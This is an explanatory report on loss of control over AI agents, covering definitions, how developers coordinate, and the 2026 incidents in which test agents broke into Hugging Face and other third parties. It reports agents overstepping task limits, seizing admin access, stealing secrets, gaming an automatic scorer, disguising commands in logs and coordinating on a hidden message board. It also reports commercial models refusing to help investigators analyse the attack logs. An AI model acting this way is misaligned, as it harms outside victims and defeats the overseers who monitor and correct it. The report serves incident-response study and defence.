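# Loss of Operational Control over Advanced AI Systems: How Developers Could Coordinate Their Response

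## What loss of operational control means and why one company cannot always handle it

An AI system is out of operational control when the organisation running it cannot keep it within the limits it has been set, whether briefly or permanently. This was mostly a subject for theorists until 2026, when AI agents (models joined to software that lets them run code, use websites or send messages) acted outside their limits during training and testing. Some got into the systems of companies and governments that had no part in the tests. The best known of the organisations they reached is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga,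 thinks the real figure is probably over 80. When an agent acts outside its limits, the company running it has to work out what to do and what it needs from others, including its competitors.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies named and defined this kind of event: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The definition appears near the start of their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" (SI) in the title means AI. An executive order directs US agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response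 Practices*.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and sets its task, imposed to define the task or to maintain human oversight.

The agencies do not say how large an action must be to count as "significant". They leave severity scores to future work and for now ask each organisation to write its own criteria, so two companies could see the same event and only one log it as an incident. An agent that oversteps inside its developer's own network can cause a control incident even if it affects nobody else.

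An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. Suppose a company tells an agent to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own payroll server and to touch nothing else. The agent finds none and breaks into a supplier's server. Nobody directed it to do that, so the company has a control incident. Now suppose that, on the same job, the agent opens a web page where a criminal has hidden text ordering any AI that reads it to break into the supplier, and the agent complies. This attack is called prompt injection. The supplier suffers the same intrusion, but the agencies class the agent's action as instructed because an adversary supplied the instruction, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model in which someone has deliberately planted a back door.

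A legal commentary in the National Law Review reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This distinction is sensible for a developer looking for causes, who would search for the hijacker if the agent was hijacked but examine the model and its training if the agent overstepped unprompted. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar calls this distinction a blind spot, and for the supplier it is one, because the supplier's logs show a break-in but may well not show who, if anyone, gave the order. The supplier therefore cannot tell which kind of event it has suffered until the operator opens its own records.

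The words "explicit or implicit" are there because no operator can write down everything an agent should leave alone. Without them, a company could argue that its agent broke no rule because nobody had written one. But somebody then has to decide afterwards what the operator had implied, which can be difficult, as one of the real cases shows. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the agents carried out the exercise against real systems. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error, which suggests that this case counts, though one could argue that the agents only did what they were instructed to do.

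The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The payroll company has had a near-miss if it discovers that its test machine had an open route to the supplier's network all week but the agent never used it.

A control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines roughly as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks security law or policy. The system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. A single event can be both. When the payroll agent breaks into the supplier, the company has a control incident and the supplier has a cybersecurity incident. But an agent can also move machinery,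 contact outsiders or make payments without authority, and a company whose agent has wired money to the wrong people may find nothing wrong with its security. NIST has begun to reorganise its guidance around this difference. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to update the agency's core incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

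### From a contained overreach to a permanent loss

A control incident can end within hours. Much of the writing on "loss of control" concerns something far worse, and using the same term for both causes confusion.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This excludes overreach with no prospect of catastrophe, however flagrantly the agent broke its limits. A hijacked agent can qualify, because the definition does not depend on who instructed the agent. Nor does it require an operator, so it would cover a system running on machines that nobody admits to owning. That case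 fits poorly into a definition built on limits "imposed by the operator".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe loss of control on a scale instead of drawing a single line in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate a cost for. They then ranked the 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence has two parts, because people may have to stop both the AI system and whatever it has started. For example, if a system has helped to release a pathogen, switching it off does not stop the epidemic.

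From this they draw three degrees:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering, difficult to contain but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Their chart scores events on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, using the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). An event costing $550 trillion scores 100, and one at the $1.4 billion boundary scores about 62.

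The least costly of the 12 scenarios is estimated to cost $30 billion, so none is a deviation. The literature had described disasters in some detail but included almost nothing at the bottom of the scale, where the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 almost certainly belong. Stix and colleagues also lacked separate data for severity and persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both, a weakness they partly concede. Every scenario therefore falls on the chart's diagonal, and the chart cannot show an event that does little damage but that nobody can stop.

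The payroll agent example shows why that kind of event matters. Suppose the company shuts the agent down an hour after it enters the supplier's server. The US agencies would call this a control incident, and on the Apollo scale it is a deviation. It meets the RAND definition only if a catastrophe was in prospect. Now suppose that before the shutdown the agent had left a copy of itself running on machines the company cannot find, and the copy does almost nothing. The US agencies would still call this a control incident, but a much more serious one. The damage is still small enough for a deviation, but a deviation must also be easy to contain, and this copy is not. A company that ranked its incidents by damage alone would put this one near the bottom.

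International documents differ in the same way. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, requires systems to be operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real event, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite explicit orders to change nothing. The event meets the EU definition but not the International AI Safety Report's, because people easily regained control. (It would also meet the agencies' definition, on any reasonable reading of "significant".) *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), falls between the two. It describes models diverging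 so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome.

Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over small failures and to misread the early signs of large ones. Loose definitions also make it harder to plan a response, because the two kinds of failure need different plans. Responding to a contained overreach takes an engineer with the authority to shut the agent down and a way to contact the victim, but no single company can write the plan needed for a system that nobody can shut down. Gruetzemacher (2026), who adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition, observes that very little work addresses what to do once a system is already operating outside human control.

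### Sharing, reporting and responding

"Coordination" can mean several different activities. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes them in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The FMF is an industry body whose members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table summarizes the brief's comparison.

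| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Continuous | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the event |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

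The payroll company is doing incident response when it stops its agent and helps the supplier clean up. If a law or an agreement requires it to notify an authority, the notice is incident reporting. Telling other developers a month later what sort of task tends to lead to such incidents is information sharing, which is ordinarily voluntary.

The FMF wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. Sharing depends on trust, and a company will tell its peers about fewer problems if it fears a fine or a lawsuit each time. The FMF therefore wants sharing arrangements that do not accidentally trigger reporting duties. Companies would share near-misses and other minor warning signs through voluntary channels and file formal reports only for events above a defined threshold. The FMF also warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, because the authority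 that receives a report may have nobody who knows how to act on it.

The argument about trust is sound but incomplete. It also suits the FMF's members, who would bear the burden of any wider reporting duty. The brief does not address the drawback that, if reporting is only voluntary, outsiders learn only of the near-misses that companies choose to mention. The brief dates from 12 May 2026, two months before the breach at Hugging Face, and accordingly treats incident response as mainly an internal matter. The affected developer's own teams lead, and outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies or sector bodies may help. The brief does not list other AI developers, although FMF members have had an agreement on sharing safety information since March 2025.

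### Why the problem may be a shared one

The most obvious reason for developers to coordinate is that these incidents harm other people. About half of the cases in the TechRadar count reached something belonging to an outside party, such as Services Australia's Medicare portal or US State Department forms. The author notes that none of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. They had no say in how anyone ran the tests. The developer also needs the victims' help to end the incident. It can stop its agent and cancel the credentials it controls, but the victims must find and revoke any access the agent obtained inside their systems.

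No single party holds all the evidence. The developer has the record of what the agent wrote and which tools it called. If an outside evaluator ran the test, the evaluator knows how it set up the machines. A cloud provider may hold the network and account records, and only the victim can see what the agent did to its systems. Logs may also be deleted before an investigation ends. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping them, but Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said that investigators cannot simply run the event again, because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. They also pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several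 connected services, and they wanted contracts to specify which vendor must notify whom. Of all the reasons for coordinating, the need to combine evidence seems to me the hardest to dispute.

The claim that similar models may fail in similar ways is more of an inference. The US agencies accept it for models within one company. In the National Law Review's summary of the practices, a developer should pause agents similar to the one that overstepped, check them for parallel failures, and have models from a different family cross-check the facts. Applying the claim to competitors' models requires a further inference. Lowery (2026), in *Rogue AI agents aren't flukes, they're patterns*, takes the run of breaches as the sign of a governance gap, and four developers disclosing cases within four months does look like a pattern. But companies that run similar tests and all start searching their logs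 after the first scandal would produce the same run of disclosures even if their models had little in common.

The last reason is competition. A company that halts work to investigate falls behind rivals that keep working, and those rivals may still learn from its findings. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* calls this a coordination problem in which no company can risk pausing alone, and reports that more than 1,000 researchers and executives have signed statements asking the US government to help coordinate a slowdown. This argument rests on incentives, and the people making it have interests of their own. It also applies only to long or broad halts, because stopping one agent or one test for a day sets a developer back very little.

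### The case that these are ordinary containment failures

Some security and legal writers think that calling the problem shared excuses the companies too easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models pursued the objectives their operators had given them, in test environments that proved less reliable than the operators expected, and did not suddenly become uncontrollable. Each company can apply the long-established remedies on its own: giving a system only the access it needs, dividing the network into compartments, and putting several layers of defence around anything important.

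A technology law scholar takes a harder line in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, arguing that the word "rogue" suggests the companies could have done little, even though computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed goal and no stated limits will try every option open to it. If that is right, a joint response body would mostly spread the blame for someone's careless set-up.

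A single company can also act faster than a group. According to MeriTalk, participants at the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A group of companies will not convene in that time, so the operator has to build beforehand whatever will stop an agent in the first minutes.

The objection fits Anthropic's incidents well, since a correct network configuration would have prevented them, but it fits OpenAI's less well. OpenAI had put a boundary in place, and Infosecurity Magazine itself concludes that the model appears to have treated that boundary as an obstacle to finishing its task, which is a different class of failure from a configuration error. The US agencies tell developers to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws in them. If so, better engineering would reduce the number of incidents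 but not necessarily eliminate them.

Neither diagnosis tells us much about permanent loss of control. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* asks how far the incidents support that stronger claim, and they support it only a little. The agents got past particular barriers in pursuit of particular tasks. A break-in during a test does not show whether people could stop a system that resisted every attempt to stop it.

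Even if the sceptics are right about the causes, some of the case for coordination remains. If a misconfigured test machine lets an agent into a third party's network, that network is still compromised, and the evidence is still split among three or four parties. The sceptics' diagnosis does weaken the argument that other companies should stop work too. If the fault lay in one firm's network settings, its rivals have reason to check their own settings but little reason to suspect their models or halt a training run.

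## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection, disclosure and response

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 probably has the fullest public record of any control incident, because the victim, the developer and outside researchers each published an account of it. Together, the accounts show that people at OpenAI had seen its agents overstepping weeks before the break-in, and that OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had stopped and announced it.

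At the time, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The two models involved in the breach were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on public release, and a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent, which did most of the damage. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent is given a weakness in a program and must produce a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing this kind of work. It relied on a sealed environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages to one another.

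### Six weeks of warnings

The first sign of trouble came in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that OpenAI had provided for downloading software. An internal team noticed the notes around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The team also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Heavy agent activity continued until late on 4 July, when it knocked the server out. Responders investigating the outage the next day discovered that agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server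 with tighter restrictions, and OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server's software, about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. The responders to the June alert had already found the board, but this information had not reached those leaders.

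Observers disagree about what kind of failure this was. CyberScoop reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) failed as much as security did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the signals that the company missed or did not act on, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the breach as a failure of incident response. The events of 27 June support IANS's view, because the monitor worked and people investigated and correctly identified the source, but then let the run continue.

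OpenAI has since installed monitoring that reads the models' written reasoning, and says this would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The June alert makes that claim less reassuring, because it came two weeks before the breach and nobody stopped the test in response. Even if OpenAI is right, an earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had made a different decision.

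### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing who was responsible for it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the technology company noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report, dates the first recorded action to 9 July and the last to 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The worst of the intrusion came over a weekend. OpenAI dates the first command its agents ran on Hugging Face's machines to the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one foothold to administrator access across several clusters of servers.

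Several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, noze reports, but nobody had raised the priority of the alerts or connected them while it was under way. Hugging Face eventually found the breach through AI-assisted sorting of security data. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had contributed to the delay.

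The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and copied four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names suggest challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and a related test. The damage was therefore limited, but the agents had enough access to do much more.

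Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but said the company did not know which model the system used. The company considered that it might be a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available model with none, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Like the supplier in the payroll example, Hugging Face could not tell from its logs whether anyone had ordered the break-in.

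Other developers' safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it analyze more than 17,000 logged events. The commercial models it tried first, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The model's help mattered because the agents had encoded their traffic, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

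OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. OpenAI was still running ExploitGym. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure. This interference was separate from the chain of events that had led to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store and took control of an underlying server. The agents acted faster than people responded, as participants at NIST's May workshop had warned might happen.

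OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered almost by accident that they were investigating the same incident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach, and that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. The companies could establish the connection only by comparing the agents' stored files, which OpenAI had, with Hugging Face's record of what an intruder had taken. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' role on 21 July.

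OpenAI took longer to stop everything. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. A developer may have many copies and variants of an experimental model, and OpenAI took nine days from the discovery to find the last of its own.

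### What the outside investigators could and could not check

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside account, was published the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do and how they behave, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

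OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined after noting in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks, which suggests that a badly sealed test environment does not fully explain the breach.

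To check how complete the data was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI had first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of intrusion. It provided the wider set only for the third visit, after the investigators had pointed out the gaps. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have had only the transcripts OpenAI selected.

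The terms of the investigation still left large gaps:

- OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.
- The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the prototype.
- Their agreement excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.
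- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions went missing without a note.

They also had to give much of the reading to AI agents because most of the transcripts were very long, and they warn that these agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

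The investigation produced good independent evidence about what the agents did, but very little about what OpenAI's staff did. The period investigated excludes the May sighting and everything from 14 July onwards. It nominally includes the alert of 27 June, but the transcripts barely go back that far, and none of the investigators' seven agreed questions concerned how staff had handled alerts. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the decisions that matter most for studying the response. The company has at least been candid in volunteering that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

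The reports published that day are hard to reconcile on two points. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had explained the breach the same way in late July. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they had a cheat that worked for every task within four hours. Judging by their reasoning, the agents were mainly looking at Hugging Face for information about the automatic scorer, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. A developer who accepts OpenAI's version would take care to keep test solutions out of reach, but could overlook an agent that put all its effort into deceiving the scorer.

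The incidents also showed that investigators may be less able to trust the log than after an ordinary software failure, because the system under investigation had been experimenting with changing it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that an agent made one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, though only in small trials. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that the investigators received. The copy of the message board is also in some doubt, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the server to edit the board. Wijk and colleagues think tampering unlikely but cannot exclude it.

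METR had recently set out what a full investigation should cover. The Decoder reports that the list includes whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. None of these questions was within the scope of the six days at OpenAI.

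### Cases that companies found by looking back

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. That day it found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, each at a different organisation. On Monday 27 July it notified those organisations and Irregular, the outside evaluator whose test environment the models had been using. It told the public on 30 July.

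Anthropic moved fast once it looked. But PBS reports that the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. For about three months, Anthropic either did not know or had not recognised what its records showed, although the evidence was in its transcripts throughout.

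The first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering material for METR, which is also investigating these incidents, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its review had missed. SecurityWeek reports that the batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and had by then notified everyone affected, according to Reuters. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has since widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases. METR's inquiry led to the discovery of an incident before METR had published anything, because Anthropic had to assemble its records for an outsider.

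It is much harder to say how often agents overstep, because each organisation counts something different. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic's first three incidents came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in 12. AISI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. The two rates are therefore not comparable, and neither can be used as a general rate.

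Meta, Google and Anthropic have all disclosed incidents that involved the same outside evaluator, Irregular. When several companies send their models to one evaluator, a single fault in its tests could cause a string of incidents like the one disclosed in 2026, which would look like an industry-wide problem with the models. The overlap does not prove that this happened. An evaluator with several clients may be the first to see that a fault affects them all, so a developer that finds a problem has good reason to contact the evaluator early. Anthropic contacted Irregular three days after it identified the incidents.

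An agent accessed Services Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, but the government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. Services Australia, the public body that runs this health payment system, could not have checked what the agent had done during that time unless its own staff had noticed the access.

The table lists the cases. Intervals are ranges where only the month of an incident is public, and a dash marks a missing date.

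| Case | Date of action | Who detected it | Affected party told | Public told | Days from action to notice | Days from action to public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 | 5 (Hugging Face), 10 (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 88–117 | 91–120 |
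| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September | 9 September | At most 251 | 221–251 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | — | 84 | — |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | — | — | — | — | — | Roughly four months until Google confirmed it |

The delay was shortest for the breach that the victim detected itself. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, went public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Most organisations that an agent might break into are less well equipped. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a victim that does not notice an intrusion is likely to wait months to hear about it.

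Manifold Security, a security firm, keeps a larger ledger of 59 incidents, in which the median time to disclosure was 70 days. By its reckoning, companies had fully disclosed the root cause in fewer than a quarter of them. The median leaves out incidents that companies have not yet disclosed, so the typical delay could well be longer. Whether a root cause has been "fully" disclosed is a matter of judgement, and a different reader could arrive at a different fraction. Manifold also has a commercial interest, because slow and incomplete disclosure by AI developers gives customers a reason to buy security from another company. The 70-day median is still consistent with the dated cases above, most of which took longer.

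### Failures that recur

None of the developers with dated cases stopped its agents before they reached an outsider. OpenAI had live alerts but did not treat them as urgent. Anthropic usually monitors its public models for misuse, but it had turned that monitoring off for these tests and found the evidence only after another company's problems prompted it to look. Better detection would have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI, which mainly needed someone with both the facts and the authority to halt the test.

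First accounts also tend to understate an incident's scope. Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, recounts that OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach does not fault the companies for such changes, provided that they date their corrections and don't silently alter earlier claims. That seems right, since waiting for certainty would delay notice to victims. But anyone who receives a first notice should therefore treat the list of affected parties as provisional and check their own systems even if they aren't on it.

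Cleaning up was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model recovered material that the earlier agents had left on the internal server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had already rebuilt that server once, after the July outage. Shutting down the agents responsible is not enough if later agents can use what they left behind. A victim has the same problem and knows less about where to look.

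Explanations of the incidents lag furthest behind. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the instructions prohibited what the agents did, did not address it, or appeared to allow it because they were loosely worded. Whether the event meets the US agencies' definition of a control incident depends on which of these is true, as does any advice to other developers about how to word their own tests.

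### What tests cannot show about products

Nearly all this evidence comes from tests run with protections deliberately removed. OpenAI's agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review used in its products. Anthropic's agents ran without the usual filters and monitoring, although the models kept their safety training. Many of the tests also involved asking the agents to break into something, which few customers do. The share of test runs that went wrong therefore can't be used to estimate how often a product will misbehave.

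OpenAI has tried to measure the difference. After the breach, it built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI also reports that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company re-examined. These are OpenAI's preliminary results about its own products, and they come from the same kind of hacking test. They provide little evidence of how an agent would behave if it spent a week inside a customer's accounts with real passwords and an ordinary but impossible assignment, the kind that prompted the first message-board notes in May. Products also run far more often than tests do, so even a rare failure could occur many times.

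Safeguards on products would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was a prototype. OpenAI never intended to release it, and only a few of its staff used it.

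## How a single developer detects, stops and recovers from an incident

Much of what a developer should do about a control incident comes from ordinary cybersecurity. In November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against US government networks. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA recommends storing logs where an intruder cannot alter them, deciding in advance who may contain an attack, and rehearsing the plan. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the month before include similar steps, as well as some that a company fighting off an outside intruder never needs, because the source of a control incident is the company's own model. The company may be running thousands of copies of that model and may still be training it.

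Seven of the ten practices cover what a developer does itself, and the other three cover whom it tells. The table groups the seven by stage. The agencies want senior leadership to decide whether work starts or resumes. The other entries under "Who decides" reflect how OpenAI has organised the work.

| Stage | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
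| Prepare (practices 1–2) | The planned task and everything the agent could reach | Senior leadership | Limits, a tested way to stop the agent, criteria for severity | The agent can do more than its task requires |
| Detect (3–4) | Records of actions, reasoning and network traffic | On-call staff | A dismissed alert or a declared incident | Staff dismiss a true alert, or an agent disables the monitor |
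| Respond (5–6) | The alert and the records behind it | Automatic rules, then on-call staff | Stopped agents, cancelled credentials, preserved evidence | A copy, program or credential stays active |
| Recover (7) | The findings and the repaired systems | Senior leadership | A full restart, a limited one or none | The repair covers only the route the agent took |

### Preparing

To prepare, the developer first lists what the agent needs for its task, then removes access to everything else. The agencies also recommend discarding machines after one use, permitting only a short list of network destinations, and letting agents communicate only through channels meant for that purpose. The agent's instructions should state its limits explicitly.

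Developers need to limit an agent's permissions even when its test environment works as designed. Bhushan (2026) notes in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the environment in AISI's tests did work as designed, but the agents still took unsanctioned actions on the live internet because they could do more than anyone had intended. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.

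Before a run begins, the developer assesses its risks and senior leadership decides whether they are acceptable. National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover several runs. This saves work, but a model may improve considerably between the first run and the last. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that federal agencies also want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executive approval is a useful check only if executives are well informed, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI did not know that its agents had a message board.

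The most useful product of this stage is a policy, enforced by software, that sets the response to particular events in advance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists unintended activity, control failures, monitor outages and tampering with monitors as events that should have a shutdown policy. A monitor outage is a reason to stop the agents even if none has done anything wrong, because the developer can no longer tell whether they are misbehaving.

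The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. They would limit AI testers to settings where exceeding their bounds could not harm anything critical, since a testing agent could itself cause a control incident. They also recommend drills and a channel for outsiders to report a suspected incident. The channel helps only if the victim can guess whose agent it is dealing with, and Hugging Face could not.

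### Detecting

Developers should monitor at four levels: the model, the software around it (the harness), the machine and the network, because an overstep that is hard to see at one level may be obvious at another. AISI declared an incident after general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, according to Scientific American. Developers can also plant canaries, decoys such as a fake password that no agent has any reason to use, so a single use is enough to raise the alarm.

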